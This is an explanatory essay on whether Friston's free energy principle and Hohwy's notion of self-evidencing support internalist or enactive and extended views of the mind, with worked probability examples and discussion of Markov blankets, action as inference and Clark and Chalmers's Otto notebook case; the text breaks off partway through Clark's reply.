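# Whether Self-Evidencing Favors Internalist or Enactive Readings of the Mind

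## What is self-evidencing, and what do internalists and enactivists disagree about?

Self-evidencing is a term from the philosophy of science that neuroscientists and philosophers of mind now apply to brains and organisms. In this use, a self-evidencing system maintains its existence by seeking out and explaining sensory input that counts as evidence for the model of the world the system embodies. The idea belongs to a family of theories that treat both perception and action as ways of making predictions and sensory input agree. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the central principle behind these theories. Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University, concluded from it that the mind sits behind a boundary around the nervous system. Others, including the philosopher Andy Clark, accept most of the same mathematics but conclude that minds can include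 bodies and sometimes tools.

### From footprints to organisms

The philosopher Carl Hempel described self-evidencing explanations in 1965. By his definition, a hypothesis is self-evidencing when the occurrence of the event it explains is "an indispensable part of the only available evidential support" for it. Hohwy's *The self-evidencing brain* gives the example of a householder who sees an unexpected footprint in the snow. The best explanation she can find is a burglar, so she comes to believe there was one. If asked for evidence of the burglar, she points to the footprint. The hypothesis explains the footprint and the footprint supports the hypothesis. This reasoning is circular, but in an ordinary and acceptable way. Astronomers likewise explain the red shift in starlight by the expansion of the universe, and cite the red shift as a main reason to believe in the expansion. The circularity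 becomes a problem only when someone doubts the footprint itself, because the householder cannot then use the burglar hypothesis as evidence for the footprint.

Friston extends the idea from a hypothesis to the model behind it, and then to the agent. A brain generates many passing hypotheses from a standing model of how the world causes sensory input. When the hypotheses explain the input well, the model gains evidence. If the agent is itself a model of its world, as Friston assumes, then evidence for the model is evidence for the agent's existence, and an agent that keeps its input unsurprising is constantly gathering such evidence. According to *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020), to exist as a living thing is to keep producing sensory evidence that one exists.

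This goes well beyond Hempel. In his example, the footprint is evidence for the householder, and it doesn't keep the burglar in existence. In Friston's version there is no outside observer, and the system that does the explaining also gains the evidence. Hohwy grants in a later paper, *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, that it sounds incongruous to equate an agent with a model. He defends the equation by arguing that on Friston's theory models represent, act and persist, and that anything that does all this deserves to count as an agent in at least a rudimentary sense. The equation matters because, if an agent is a model, the boundary of the agent has to be the boundary of the model.

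### Surprise and free energy

"Evidence" here is a number. Let s stand for the sensory input and m for the model. The model evidence is p(s | m), the probability that the model gives to that input. Surprise is its negative logarithm:

surprise = −ln p(s | m)

Surprise here measures how improbable an input is under a model, which is different from the feeling of surprise. It is zero for an input the model treats as certain and grows without limit as the probability falls. It also depends on the model, so being out of water is very surprising for a fish but not for a lizard. Because surprise is the negative logarithm of model evidence, lowering surprise is the same as raising model evidence. The long-run average of surprise is entropy, so a system whose surprise stays low on average keeps returning to a limited set of states, which for an animal are the states in which it stays alive.

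A system cannot in general work out its own surprise. It would have to go through every way in which the input might have come about, as Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, explain. But it can work out a quantity that is never smaller than surprise. Let c stand for the hidden causes, the states that produce the input and that the system can only infer, and let q(c) be the system's current estimate of how probable each cause is. Free energy is then

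F = −ln p(s | m) + D[q(c) ‖ p(c | s, m)]

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the system's estimate with the true posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule yields from the model and the input. A divergence is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise, and the two are equal when the estimate matches the true posterior. The system can calculate this bound without knowing the surprise, because the two terms combine into the average under q(c) of ln[q(c) / p(s, c | m)], which contains only the system's estimate, its model and its input.

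An invented example shows how free energy is minimized. A lizard's model allows two causes for its skin temperature, being in the sun (prior probability 0.9) or in the shade (0.1). Its skin now registers cool, which the model gives a probability of 0.2 in the sun and 0.8 in the shade. The model evidence is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the surprise is 1.35 nats. By Bayes' rule, the probability of sun is now 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. If the lizard keeps its prior of 0.9 as its estimate, the divergence from the correct probabilities is 0.12, which added to the surprise gives a free energy of 1.47. If it updates its estimate to 0.69 for sun and 0.31 for shade, the divergence disappears and free energy falls to 1.35.

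That is perception, and it can't get below 1.35, because a better opinion about the causes doesn't change the probability of the input. To get lower, the lizard needs different input, so it crawls until its skin registers warm. Warm skin has a probability of 0.8 in the sun and 0.2 in the shade, which makes the model evidence 0.74 and the surprise 0.30. Active inference is this second way of reducing prediction error, in which the lizard acts so that the input comes to match the prediction.

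| | Estimate (sun, shade) | Model evidence | Surprise (nats) | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool skin, prior kept | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.35 | 1.47 |
| Cool skin, estimate updated | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.26 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Warm skin after moving, estimate updated | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the estimate from the prior, and accuracy is the average log probability of the input under the estimate. When the lizard updated its estimate, complexity rose by 0.164 nats and accuracy by 0.288, so free energy fell by 0.124. Ramstead and colleagues note that action can reduce free energy only through accuracy, by bringing the system the kind of input it predicted.

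In this story, the lizard moves towards warmth because its model gives warm skin a high probability, not because it has a separate desire for warmth. The full theory treats goals the same way. In Hohwy's example, someone predicts that she is travelling on a train, registers the error, and moves about until she is on one. In the full theory, agents also compare whole courses of action by the free energy they expect from each, which the simplified lizard example leaves out.

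It also leaves out precision, which the later arguments rely on. Precision is the inverse of variance and measures how far a signal is to be trusted. Revising the estimate and moving both reduce the mismatch, and according to the theory, precision determines which happens. Suppose a sensor with a variance of 4 gives an error of 2 degrees. Its precision is 0.25, so the squared error weighted by precision is 1. For a sensor with a variance of 0.25, the precision is 4 and the same error gives a weighted squared error of 16. The second sensor's error is worth reacting to, while the noisier first sensor's hardly is. On this account, attention is just this weighting of errors by their expected precision.

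Hohwy uses precision to explain how movement starts. Before an arm moves, the brain predicts the bodily sensation of the arm in its new position, and the current sensation contradicts that prediction. If the brain treated the current sensation as precise, it would drop the prediction and the arm would stay still. So the brain must expect less precision from the current input, which lets the prediction persist until reflexes move the arm and make it true. Bodily sensation should therefore dim generally during movement, including sensation that the movement doesn't cause. In support, Hohwy cites computer modelling and the fact that people have trouble tickling themselves. He and two colleagues found that this holds even for people under the illusion of having swapped bodies with someone else. The tickling result is consistent with the general claim but supports it only weakly, because the person's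 own movement causes the sensation.

### Markov blankets

All of these formulas include a sensory input, s, but none of them specifies what receives it. To specify this, Friston uses the Markov blanket, a tool from the study of probabilistic networks that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. In a network of variables with arrows from influences to what they influence, the Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents (whatever influences it directly), its children (whatever it influences directly) and the other parents of its children. Given the values of these, the rest of the network provides no further information about the variable. In symbols, with x inside the blanket, y outside it and b for the blanket, p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b).

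The definition fails without the children's other parents. Suppose the variable is whether it rained last night. Air pressure is a parent and the wet lawn is a child. The sprinkler also wets the lawn, so it is another parent of that child. Someone who knows only that the lawn is wet can learn about the rain by finding out whether the sprinkler was on, because rain becomes much more likely if it was off. The sprinkler therefore belongs in the blanket. Once the pressure, the lawn and the sprinkler are known, the muddy shoes by the door and the water bill add no information about the rain.

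Friston replaces the single variable with a set of states and divides the blanket into sensory and active states. *Knowing one's place* sets out the full division into external, sensory, active and internal states. External states influence sensory states, which influence internal states. Internal states influence active states, which influence external states. Internal states do not directly influence sensory states, and external states do not directly influence active states, so inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. For a single cell, Ramstead and colleagues treat the cell's contents as internal, the surface of its membrane as sensory and the actin filaments of its internal skeleton as active. *Answering Schrödinger's question* gives two further examples, the surfaces of our sense organs and a suitable set of nodes around one province of the World Wide Web.

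The web example shows how the vocabulary can mislead. *Markov blankets in the brain* points out that "sensory" and "active" are just names for statistical constructs. A state can be sensory in this sense even in a system that senses nothing. A blanket marks a pattern of dependence among variables, not a barrier, and the two sides still influence each other through it.

The Markov blanket determines which system the evidence supports. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) identifies model evidence with the probability of the blanket states given a particular Markov blanket. If the blanket is drawn elsewhere, s changes, and so do the internal states and the system gaining evidence for itself. In the lizard example, the input was skin temperature, but we left open whether the lizard's muscles belonged to the system or to its surroundings. Hohwy would put them outside, among the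 hidden causes that the brain has to infer, while someone who draws the blanket around the whole body would put them inside, and the arithmetic comes out the same either way.

### A theory of brains and a principle about everything that persists

The term "self-evidencing" draws on two theories, which Hohwy treats as one. The first, prediction error minimization, is a theory of the brain. For the sake of argument, Hohwy assumes its strong form, in which the brain does nothing but reduce the mismatch between predicted and actual input. In the proposed mechanism, higher levels of the cortex send predictions to lower levels, the lower levels send back whatever the predictions failed to cover, and each level explains away what it can of the error that reaches it from below.

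The free energy principle is Friston's claim that one can describe any system that persists as minimizing free energy. Early statements of it concern living things, which stay within a limited range of states instead of dispersing. More recent ones cover any physical thing that exists. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* says the principle explains why such things look as if they were inferring the properties of their environment. It compares the principle to the principle of least action in physics, a general principle from which one derives the mechanics of particular systems. The free energy principle does not name any mechanism, and Ramstead and colleagues, who include Friston and advocate the principle, say it does not by itself explain the processes that make up living systems.

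In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark distinguishes self-evidencing from prediction error minimization with the example of a single-celled organism that swims along chemical gradients. The cell survives, so it keeps its long-run surprise low and counts as self-evidencing. But it may do this through fixed reactions to the chemicals it meets, with no top-down predictions and so no prediction error to minimize. Saying that it "predicts" nutrients is either false or a loose way of saying that its structure suits the places where it can live.

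Clark seems to be right about this. Hohwy himself allows in his notes that free energy equals the sum of prediction error only under some simplifying assumptions, so the two are not strictly the same. The distinction affects where to draw the boundary of the mind. If self-evidencing is what predicting brains do, then a natural candidate is the boundary around whatever does the predicting. But if every persisting system does it, then cells, livers and whole organisms are self-evidencing too, each behind its own blanket, and an argument that moves from the general principle to the brain has to give some further reason why the brain's boundary is the mind's.

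### Four claims about the mind

This dispute involves at least four claims, and a person can hold some without the others. The parties nevertheless often group "embodied, enactive and extended" approaches together and contrast them all with internalism.

Internalism here is the view that all perceptual and cognitive processing happens inside the boundary. Neurocentric internalists draw that boundary around the nervous system. Hohwy, who holds this view, thinks the mind begins where receptors deliver sensory input and ends, mainly in the spinal cord, where predictions about movement are sent to the muscles.

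The claim that the mind is embodied comes in several versions. Hohwy accepts the version that says understanding perception requires taking account of the body. On his view, the brain represents the body as one of the causes of its input, and different bodies lead to different expectations. He denies the stronger claim that bodily processes outside the nervous system are parts of cognitive processes. More radical writers hold that the brain doesn't need internal representations at all, because it has a body and a world to work with. Hohwy considers this inconsistent with prediction error minimization, since a system can only predict the effects of hidden causes that it represents.

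The extended mind hypothesis holds that things outside the body can be part of the mind. Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that a notebook could be part of what realizes the beliefs of a man with mild Alzheimer's disease who relies on it as other people rely on memory. Everyone agrees that the notebook affects his thinking, but philosophers disagree about whether it is part of the thinking (a constitutive role) or only an input to it (a causal role). Teoharie (2026), in *Direct input variables*, accepts the observation behind the hypothesis, that a phone with a weather app reduces a person's uncertainty far more than a rock or a river does, but denies that the phone is any part of the mind.

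Enactivism is a claim about what cognition is, and it only implies a claim about where cognition happens. Francisco Varela and colleagues, who named the approach in 1991, described cognition as "the enactment of a world and a mind" out of a history of actions. As enactivists have developed the idea, cognition consists in the activity by which a living agent sustains itself and makes sense of its surroundings. This differs from the extended mind thesis. Clark and Chalmers argue from the role the notebook plays, and their argument does not require anything to be alive. An enactivist could deny that the notebook is part of the mind for just that reason. It is less clear how far enactivism differs from internalism. Hohwy calls self-evidencing the "epistemic cousin" of the self-organization to which enactivists appeal. He challenges them to show that their notion does not also involve an evidentiary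 boundary, his term for the line separating a model and its evidence from the hidden causes of that evidence.

An argument for one of these claims may therefore have no bearing on the others. For instance, showing that perception depends on action does not establish that any of it takes place outside the skull. The word "internalism" can also mean different things. Clark complains that Hohwy sometimes seems to use it only to mean that a Markov blanket separates the acting organism from the wider world, which theorists of embodied and extended cognition never denied.

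Few participants in the dispute reject boundaries. The disagreement is over whether self-evidencing requires one boundary and, if it does, where that boundary runs. Clark accepts that organisms have Markov blankets but denies that the blanket is unique or fixed. Ramstead and colleagues accept that a blanket statistically secludes internal states, but hold that the boundary relevant to cognition depends on the scale and on what one wants to explain. Teoharie agrees with Hohwy that the boundary is fixed around the brain, and reports another camp that thinks Markov blankets cannot settle the question.

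## Why does Hohwy conclude that the mind stops at the nervous system?

Hohwy draws the boundary in two stages. He first argues from the nature of evidence that any system that works by prediction has a boundary, and then uses claims about the human body to place it at the sense organs and the spinal cord. His main statement of the argument is *The self-evidencing brain*, which appeared in the philosophy journal *Noûs* in 2016. He does not number his premises, but they come to something like this:

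1. When a hypothesis explains a piece of evidence, the evidence supports the hypothesis, so the two form a circle.
2. The causes of the evidence lie outside the circle, and the system can only infer them.
3. All the inferring happens inside the circle.
4. Perception, attention, action and every other mental process consist of such inferring.
5. Whatever the system infers, it represents, and what it represents is not part of the mind.
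6. The human brain infers limbs, internal organs, tools and other people.
7. So the human mind consists of the brain and its sensory states, meaning the states of the sense organs.

Premise 4 is the strong form of prediction error minimization, which Hohwy assumes but does not defend. The argument needs this premise because otherwise a process in the muscles or gut might belong to the mind without inferring anything.

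### Which premises are formal and which are empirical

Premise 1 follows from the probability calculus. By Bayes' rule, for a hypothesis h and evidence e,

p(h | e) / p(h) = p(e | h) / p(e)

The left side is the factor by which the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis. The right side is the factor by which the hypothesis raises the probability of the evidence, and the two are always equal. Say the householder who finds a footprint in the snow had given burglary a probability of 0.02. She thinks a footprint has a probability of 0.6 if there was a burglar and 0.03 if there wasn't, which makes its overall probability about 0.041. A burglar makes the footprint 14.5 times as likely, so the footprint makes the burglar 14.5 times as likely, and the probability of burglary rises to 0.29. (The numbers are invented.)

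Hohwy argues from the circle to a boundary by supposing that someone blames the footprint on hoaxers rather than a burglar. If hoaxers would have left the same print with the same probability, the footprint can't favour either hypothesis. The householder could look for other evidence, such as a broken lock, but a brain cannot do this for its sensory input as a whole, because anything it checked would reach it as more sensory input. It can only infer the causes of that input.

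Premises 2 and 3 are also formal, once the system has a Markov blanket. Free energy depends only on the system's model, its current estimate and its input, and none of these lies outside the blanket. Hohwy makes the same point with differential equations. If x stands for the internal states and b for the blanket states, the internal states change according to

dx/dt = f(x, b)

with no variable for anything outside. He observes that none of the variables in the equations for a mind refer to objects beyond the nervous system and its receptors. But that depends on what x already includes. Someone who draws the blanket around the whole body gets an equation of the same form, in which x covers the muscles and the heart as well. The formal premises give every system with a blanket an inside, and they leave open which of these systems is the mind.

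Premise 5 is a philosophical claim about representing a thing and having it as a part, rather than a formal or empirical claim. As it stands, it is too strong for Hohwy's own purposes. He says that the brain is itself a hidden cause, and that a person who plans a route treats her own mental states and her body as causes in the world. He also quotes Friston's view that an agent's model includes a model of the agent as part of its environment. If nothing the brain infers could be part of the mind, the brain's own states would fall outside the mind whenever the brain modelled them.

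The obvious repair is to exclude only those things that the system infers and that take no part in the inferring. The argument then no longer excludes the brain, but premise 6 becomes harder to support, because showing that the brain models its limbs is no longer enough. Hohwy would have to show that limbs contribute nothing to the inferring itself, which many theorists of embodied cognition dispute. He can reply that, on his theory, inferring consists of passing predictions, errors and estimates of precision between levels of a hierarchy, and muscles do not seem to do that. But this is an empirical claim about muscles, and the earlier premises do not establish it.

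Hohwy's stated reason for premise 6 is that bodies, objects and other people affect one another, so their combined effect on the senses isn't the sum of their separate effects. For example, a phone under a pile of papers in a drawer sends no light to the eye. To find and use it, a person needs a model of the phone, of the things that may hide it, and of how her fingers, eyes, ears and voice interact with it. Without that model, she can't predict what she will see and feel. This is a good reason to think that brains model phones and fingers, but a weaker reason to put fingers outside the mind, since neurons also interact in ways that don't simply add up. Hohwy calls it only an "initial reason", and where exactly he draws the boundary depends more on how he thinks movement works.

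### The spinal cord, the heart and the gut

On a traditional account of movement, the brain computes motor commands and sends them to the muscles. On the active inference account, it instead sends down predictions of the signals that the body's position sensors are about to send. Stretch receptors in the muscles send signals up, and according to Hohwy, these meet the predictions in the dorsal horn, the region at the back of the spinal cord where sensory fibres arrive.

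Suppose the brain predicts the signals it would receive with the elbow bent at 90 degrees, but the signals from the receptors correspond to 120. The mismatch triggers a reflex arc, a loop of nerve and muscle. The muscle contracts, changing the signals until they match the prediction. Once the brain has sent its prediction, the body, in Hohwy's words, "does its own thing until the predictions come true". He puts part of the boundary at the dorsal horn because the brain's contribution is complete once the prediction is handed over there. The brain has to infer everything that happens afterward, just as it infers any other cause of its sensory input.

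The rest of the boundary runs through the receptors for the outside world, for the position of the body and for its internal condition. Hohwy sometimes describes the mind as skull-bound, but this boundary extends well beyond the skull. It includes the stretch receptors in the biceps, for example, though not the muscle itself. The boundary also doesn't quite match that of the nervous system. Motor neurons in the spinal cord carry out the reflex, so they lie outside the mind if it ends where the brain delivers its predictions. In effect, Hohwy defines the mind by a role in prediction, which nervous tissue mostly happens to fill.

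The boundary's exact location also depends on whether the theory of movement is right. If the signals from the brain were commands rather than predictions, the dorsal horn would not compare predictions with sensations, and Hohwy would lose his reason for drawing the boundary there. He could still draw it somewhere else in the motor system, so this would not refute neurocentrism in general.

Similar reasoning places the heart and gut outside the mind. Receptors inside the body send the brain signals about heart rate and digestion, and Hohwy thinks the brain handles these signals just as it handles light and sound. It predicts them and revises its estimate of their causes when the predictions fail. A person's heartbeat is therefore in principle as hidden from her as the distant galaxies whose movement explains the red shift an astronomer measures. The brain has to infer both causes, however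 near or far they are.

The body still matters in Hohwy's account. Without one, he says, a brain could reduce prediction error only by revising its hypotheses and simplifying its model, because it could never change its input. He describes the body as a complement to the mind in this sense. Keeping the brain alive doesn't make the heart part of the mind, since the oxygen in the room also keeps the brain alive and hardly anyone would count it as part of a mind. The gut is a harder case because its wall contains an extensive network of neurons. A boundary around all nervous tissue would include that network, but Hohwy's criterion would exclude it unless it took part in the brain's predicting. This again suggests that "nervous system" is only an approximate name for what he means.

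### How action becomes inference

Enactivists and others often cite action as evidence that the mind extends into the world. Hohwy tries to rebut this by arguing that even acting is something the brain does behind its boundary.

Hohwy relies on his account of how movement starts, in which the brain lowers the precision it expects of the current input from the muscles. Suppose the brain predicts that the arm is raised by 40 degrees while the input indicates 0, and it averages the two, weighting each by its precision. With a precision of 1 for the prediction and 4 for the input, the average is 8 degrees, close to the input. If the expected precision of the input drops to 0.25, the average is 32 degrees. Most of the error then remains, and the reflexes remove it by raising the arm. Once the input matches the prediction, the brain can raise the input's expected precision again.

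Hohwy argues that the expected precision drops because the world keeps changing. For a short time, a creature can keep its prediction error low by staying where it is and revising its hypotheses. But no signal stays strong forever, so a creature that keeps sampling the same input should expect that input to become less reliable and its prediction error to rise slowly. This expectation gives it a reason to act and also weakens the input that was holding the action back. The explanation seems to suit slow changes, such as an animal's growing restlessness, better than quick ones. Someone can raise an arm as soon as a friend asks, before the signals from the arm have had much time to deteriorate.

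Hohwy predicts that bodily sensation dims generally during movement, which would explain why people have trouble tickling themselves. But the brain might instead forecast the touch of the person's own hand and cancel only that sensation, which would explain the trouble equally well. The body-swap illusion slightly favors Hohwy's explanation, because people still couldn't tickle themselves during it, even though a cancellation that relied on an accurate forecast would probably have failed. A better test would be to have someone else touch people while they are moving, because Hohwy's account predicts that this touch would feel duller too.

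Hohwy's 2017 chapter *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* applies the same idea to everyday action. Someone watching a soap opera wants to switch to the news. Her brain has learned that a certain finger movement goes with a change of channel, so it prioritizes the still-false hypothesis that her finger is pressing the button on the remote control. That hypothesis predicts certain sensations in her arm and hand, and her reflexes bring them about. Hohwy says that an explanation of what her brain does can "throw away the world". He means that the explanation only has to mention associations among her internal states and the sensory and active states of her blanket, not that the remote control has no effects.

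This shows how the theory can describe the start of an action without referring to anything outside the brain. It is less clear whether the whole action is inference. A woman whose arm has become paralysed without her knowledge might form the same prediction and give it the same precision, but she wouldn't change the channel. Hohwy writes of "the mental event of acting", and he explains the part of an action that happens before the dorsal horn. An enactivist can accept that explanation and reply that an action also includes the movement, so a theory that stops at the spinal cord describes only how actions begin.

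### What Hohwy concedes

Hohwy points out that prediction error minimization is a functionalist theory. It defines a mental state by which state the system moves into next, and what output it produces, when it receives a given input. This definition doesn't mention neurons. Hohwy says that anything could in principle realize such a system, including a brain combined with other equipment, and that the key formal concepts came from machine learning and statistical physics. An object inside the boundary that helped make the predictions would be part of what realizes the mental state. So the claim that minds stop at the nervous system is about how humans are built, and a creature built differently could have a mind that stops somewhere else.

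He also says that he has no conclusive argument against the extended mind, though he believes his reasons for thinking that a notebook is better understood as a trusted source of input are hard to answer completely. He acknowledges that "explanatory pragmatics" play a part in his case. He doesn't object to explanations that usefully treat brain, body and surroundings as one coupled system, as long as they don't blur the evidentiary boundary.

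Hohwy's most damaging concession is that there can be more than one boundary. A brain without its lowest level of processing would still generate hypotheses and explain the input that reached it, so it would have a circle and a boundary of its own. Hohwy accepts that agents can nest inside one another, some smaller than the nervous system and some larger. He grants that giving priority to the neural boundary needs "some further argument", and suggests comparing how well the candidates keep prediction error low in the long run. Premises 1 to 6 therefore establish at most that the nervous system is one good candidate for the mind. To conclude that it is the mind, Hohwy needs a way of ranking the candidates.

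### The new definition of internalism

In the 2017 chapter, Hohwy proposes that a model is internal when it lies within a Markov blanket. He rejects the more natural answer, that it is internal because it is in the brain. Machine learning and computational science also use internal models, so being internal can't depend on being in a biological organ. On this account, internalism is the view that all perceptual and cognitive processing happens within the blanket.

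The definition makes no mention of where the blanket runs, and this changes who counts as an internalist:

| Position of the blanket | Internalist in the neural sense? | Internalist by the 2017 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Around the brain and its receptors | Yes | Yes |
| Around the whole body | No | Yes |
| Around a person and a notebook | No | Yes |
| No blanket between mind and world | No | No |

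Hohwy notes that this makes Clark an internalist. He suggests that the two would still disagree about whether internal models are rich reconstructions of the world and whether such models reduce the role of action.

Clark replies that the dispute was over whether cognition is "brain-bound", a term from his earlier work, and not over this kind of internalism. On the free energy principle, the model is the whole organism, so saying that everything happens inside the model only means that organisms have blankets, which his side accepts. Defenders of embodied and extended minds hold that the boundary a theorist stresses depends on what she is trying to explain. Clark adds that enactivists have been writing since the 1970s about how a living cell makes its own boundary, so they can hardly be hostile to boundaries as such.

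Clark has the stronger argument where his own view is concerned, because a definition on which a mind made up of a person and a notebook counts as internal doesn't capture what he and Hohwy disagree about. But the new definition does exclude some positions. Hohwy says that many embodied and enactive approaches try to "obliterate" the blanket, and in the 2016 paper he quotes the philosopher Susan Hurley, who wrote that the self does not hide between perception and behaviour but reappears "out in the open". Taken literally, her view does away with the boundary, so it would still count as opposed to internalism. Clark replies that, on the whole, the approaches he defends do not do away with the boundary.

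The rest of the chapter suggests that Hohwy did not give up the neural claim when he changed the definition. When he discusses action, he identifies the system inside the Markov blanket as "the brain in this case" and describes the limbs as hidden states external to the blanket. He refers readers to the 2016 paper on where to place the blanket and how much it can include. So he still believes that human minds stop at the nervous system, but this is no longer part of what he means by internalism. It is a further claim about humans, which the definition does not support.

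The two claims now need different kinds of defence. The claim that the mind is inside some blanket is quite secure, because it follows almost immediately from identifying the mind with a self-evidencing model, but the claim that the blanket surrounds the nervous system is as uncertain as it was in 2016. Hohwy ends the chapter by saying that including action cannot change the "staunchly internalist" nature of the scheme. He has shown this only for the first claim, though a reader who takes "internalist" in its older sense will think he has shown it for the second as well.

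### From the brain to the agent

Hohwy's later work moves further towards the general principle. In *Self-supervision, normativity and the free energy principle* (2020), he argues that the free energy principle is best understood as a conceptual and mathematical analysis of what it is for a self-organizing system to exist. On this reading, mathematical and conceptual arguments support the principle, and experiments test only "process theories", which describe how particular systems carry out perception, decision and action. He thinks the principle is attractive because it explains self-supervision, a system's ability to learn and correct itself without labelled examples or other outside help.

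Hohwy adds in his notes that the free energy principle is general enough that it may apply to a single fat cell, which doesn't share a cognitive architecture with human beings, and that the principle doesn't imply any cognitive architecture by itself. A theorist has to add assumptions about the system to get one. The 2016 case for a neural boundary relied on such assumptions, including the hierarchy of predictions in the cortex and the comparison in the dorsal horn. By Hohwy's own later standards, then, the free energy principle alone cannot establish that the mind stops at the nervous system.

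Self-supervision doesn't settle the matter either. It requires that a system work without outside help, but what counts as outside help depends on where the system ends. A pupil whose teacher marks her answers is learning under supervision, but if the system includes both pupil and teacher, the marking is internal to it. Hohwy does suggest that agents differ from mere mechanisms because they can work out how much free energy to expect from different actions and choose between them on that basis. This would rule out the fat cell, or at least make it a very poor candidate, but the criterion concerns what an agent must be able to do, not what it has to be made of. In 2022 work on consciousness, he similarly wrote that self-evidencing is part of what it means for a self-organizing system to exist, rather than a function that some creatures evolved.

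Hohwy's *The self-evidencing agent* (MIT Press, 2026) has "agent" in its title where the 2016 paper had "brain", and he writes in the introduction that humans are embodied creatures. He says he is equally suspicious of philosophies that emphasize only the disconnected, internal side of experience and those that emphasize only the connected, embodied side. Read alone, these remarks might suggest that he had moved towards his critics.

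But the introduction also says that the mind's activity happens only within the system, "blanketed behind our sensory organs", where the mind varies its model to get feedback from parts of the body and from the environment. This is the 2016 arrangement, in which the body lies outside the boundary with everything else. Hohwy describes our situation as "inescapable causal embedding but with profound epistemic solitude", and accepts that some readers will find the account disembodied. He grants embodiment in a causal sense, in that bodies connect us to the world and provide us with evidence, as he had always said.

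Hohwy even strengthens one part of the old argument. His earlier book, *The Predictive Mind*, began with perception, then explained attention through precision, and brought in action afterwards. The new book treats the control of precision as basic and derives attention, action and perception from it. He had relied on precision to treat the start of a movement as inference, so making it basic makes action even more firmly a product of internal processes.

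The introduction softens the grounds for the neural boundary. Hohwy contrasts a "low road", which collects evidence that brains use prediction to solve one problem after another, with a "high road", which reasons a priori from what it is for something to exist. He takes the high road, where self-evidencing describes any self-organizing thing and the structure of brains and bodies, "or of other animals, or machines", is a matter for process theories. He thinks the signs for those theories are promising but says the empirical evidence is not yet decisive. So he keeps the boundary behind the sense organs but no longer claims that it follows from the theory he is defending. The dorsal horn's role now belongs to the process theory of human movement, and a discovery about spinal reflexes could shift the boundary without affecting the free energy principle.

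## Can a notebook, a tool or the body be part of a self-evidencing mind?

Hohwy's argument for a neural boundary works only if muscles, notebooks and phones take no part in the brain's inferring. The dispute therefore depends on the difference between causing a process and constituting it. Coffee makes a person think faster, but nobody counts the coffee as part of her thinking. The moves in a chess game, however, constitute the game rather than cause it. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two philosophers who reject the extended mind, accuse its defenders of confusing these relations by showing that an object is closely coupled to a mind and then concluding that it is part of that mind. To answer them, a defender has to say what role a thing must play to count as a part.

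### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers compared two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. Their claim was about standing beliefs, which people hold even when they aren't thinking about them. Clark's example is the belief that Missouri is one of the United States.

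They supported this with what philosophers now call the parity principle. It holds that if part of the world does a job we would readily call cognitive inside the head, that part belongs to the cognitive process for as long as it does the job. The principle makes location irrelevant but doesn't specify which jobs are cognitive. Prediction error minimization provides a criterion, because in its strong form every mental process consists of reducing prediction error.

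Hohwy can therefore accept the principle and deny that the notebook does the job. A notebook does not seem to exchange predictions and errors with Otto's brain as the levels of the cortex do with one another. Hohwy challenges defenders of the extended mind to describe a role for it that clearly counts as minimizing prediction error. (He also objects that Otto and his notebook would not keep error low in the long run, and that counting them as one system would give Otto's body two agents.)

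### The notebook as a trusted cause

Hohwy still has to explain why the notebook matters so much more to Otto than most objects do. On his account, to intend to visit the museum is to predict the sensory input of being there. Many sequences of input could lead there, such as the trees and joggers on a walk through the park or the cars and shoppers along the main road. The brain ranks these sequences, or policies, by how well it expects each to keep prediction error down. Otto's favoured policy includes the sight and feel of his notebook, because he would probably get lost without it. He also expects the notebook's input to be precise, so he trusts it about as much as other people trust their memories.

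Suppose Otto has a vague feeling that the museum is near 40th Street, with a precision of 0.01. He reads "53rd Street" in his notebook and gives that a precision of 1. His precision-weighted average is (0.01 × 40 + 1 × 53) / 1.01, or about 52.9, so he heads for 53rd Street. Suppose also that Inga remembers 53rd Street with a precision of 1, and a stranger waves vaguely towards 40th, which she gives a precision of 0.01. Her average is also about 52.9, because the formula treats a remembered number and a number just read in the same way. High precision therefore explains why Otto relies on the notebook, but not why the notebook is outside his mind. To explain that, Hohwy also needs the fact that Otto's number reaches him through his eyes.

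Clark and Chalmers had already considered the reply that Otto merely has beliefs about his notebook, and said it adds "spurious complexity". Nobody explains Inga's trip by saying she believes her memory contains the address and decides to consult it. Otto uses his notebook just as automatically, so they thought his trip should get an equally simple explanation.

Hohwy answers that the two cases differ in what the brain models. Inga's memory of the address acts as a top-down prior that makes some input more probable than other input, and her model contains no variable for the memory itself. Otto's brain has to model the notebook as an object that causes some of his sensations. It is therefore accurate to say that Otto has a belief about his notebook, but needless to add that Inga has one about her memory. Hohwy accounts for Otto's automatic use of the notebook by saying that the brain gives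 extra weight to errors from trusted sources and that active inference is unconscious anyway.

This contrast holds in simple cases, since Otto has to find his notebook and Inga doesn't have to find her memory. But people also model their own memories. Someone who writes a shopping list expects to forget the milk, yet her memory is still part of her mind even though she doubts it. Hohwy's better reason for excluding the notebook is that it does none of the predicting.

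### Does every part of a mind have to predict?

Clark replies that a part of a predicting system need not do any predicting. The shape of a person's hand helps her keep free energy low when she grips things, but it sends no predictions and receives no errors. Even if all present thinking had to involve prediction error, Otto's notebook could still hold a standing belief, because the belief has to enter the prediction process only when he uses it.

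Clark asks us to imagine an alien whose brain works by prediction but can also store exact pictures of what the alien sees, like screenshots. The pictures sit inertly in biological storage, and when the alien retrieves one, its brain has to interpret it much as it would interpret new sensory input. Clark expects us to count this store as part of the alien's mind without hesitation. Otto's notebook is just as inert, and Otto also has to interpret what he finds in it. Clark concludes that only prejudice in favour of skin and skull could lead us to treat the two differently.

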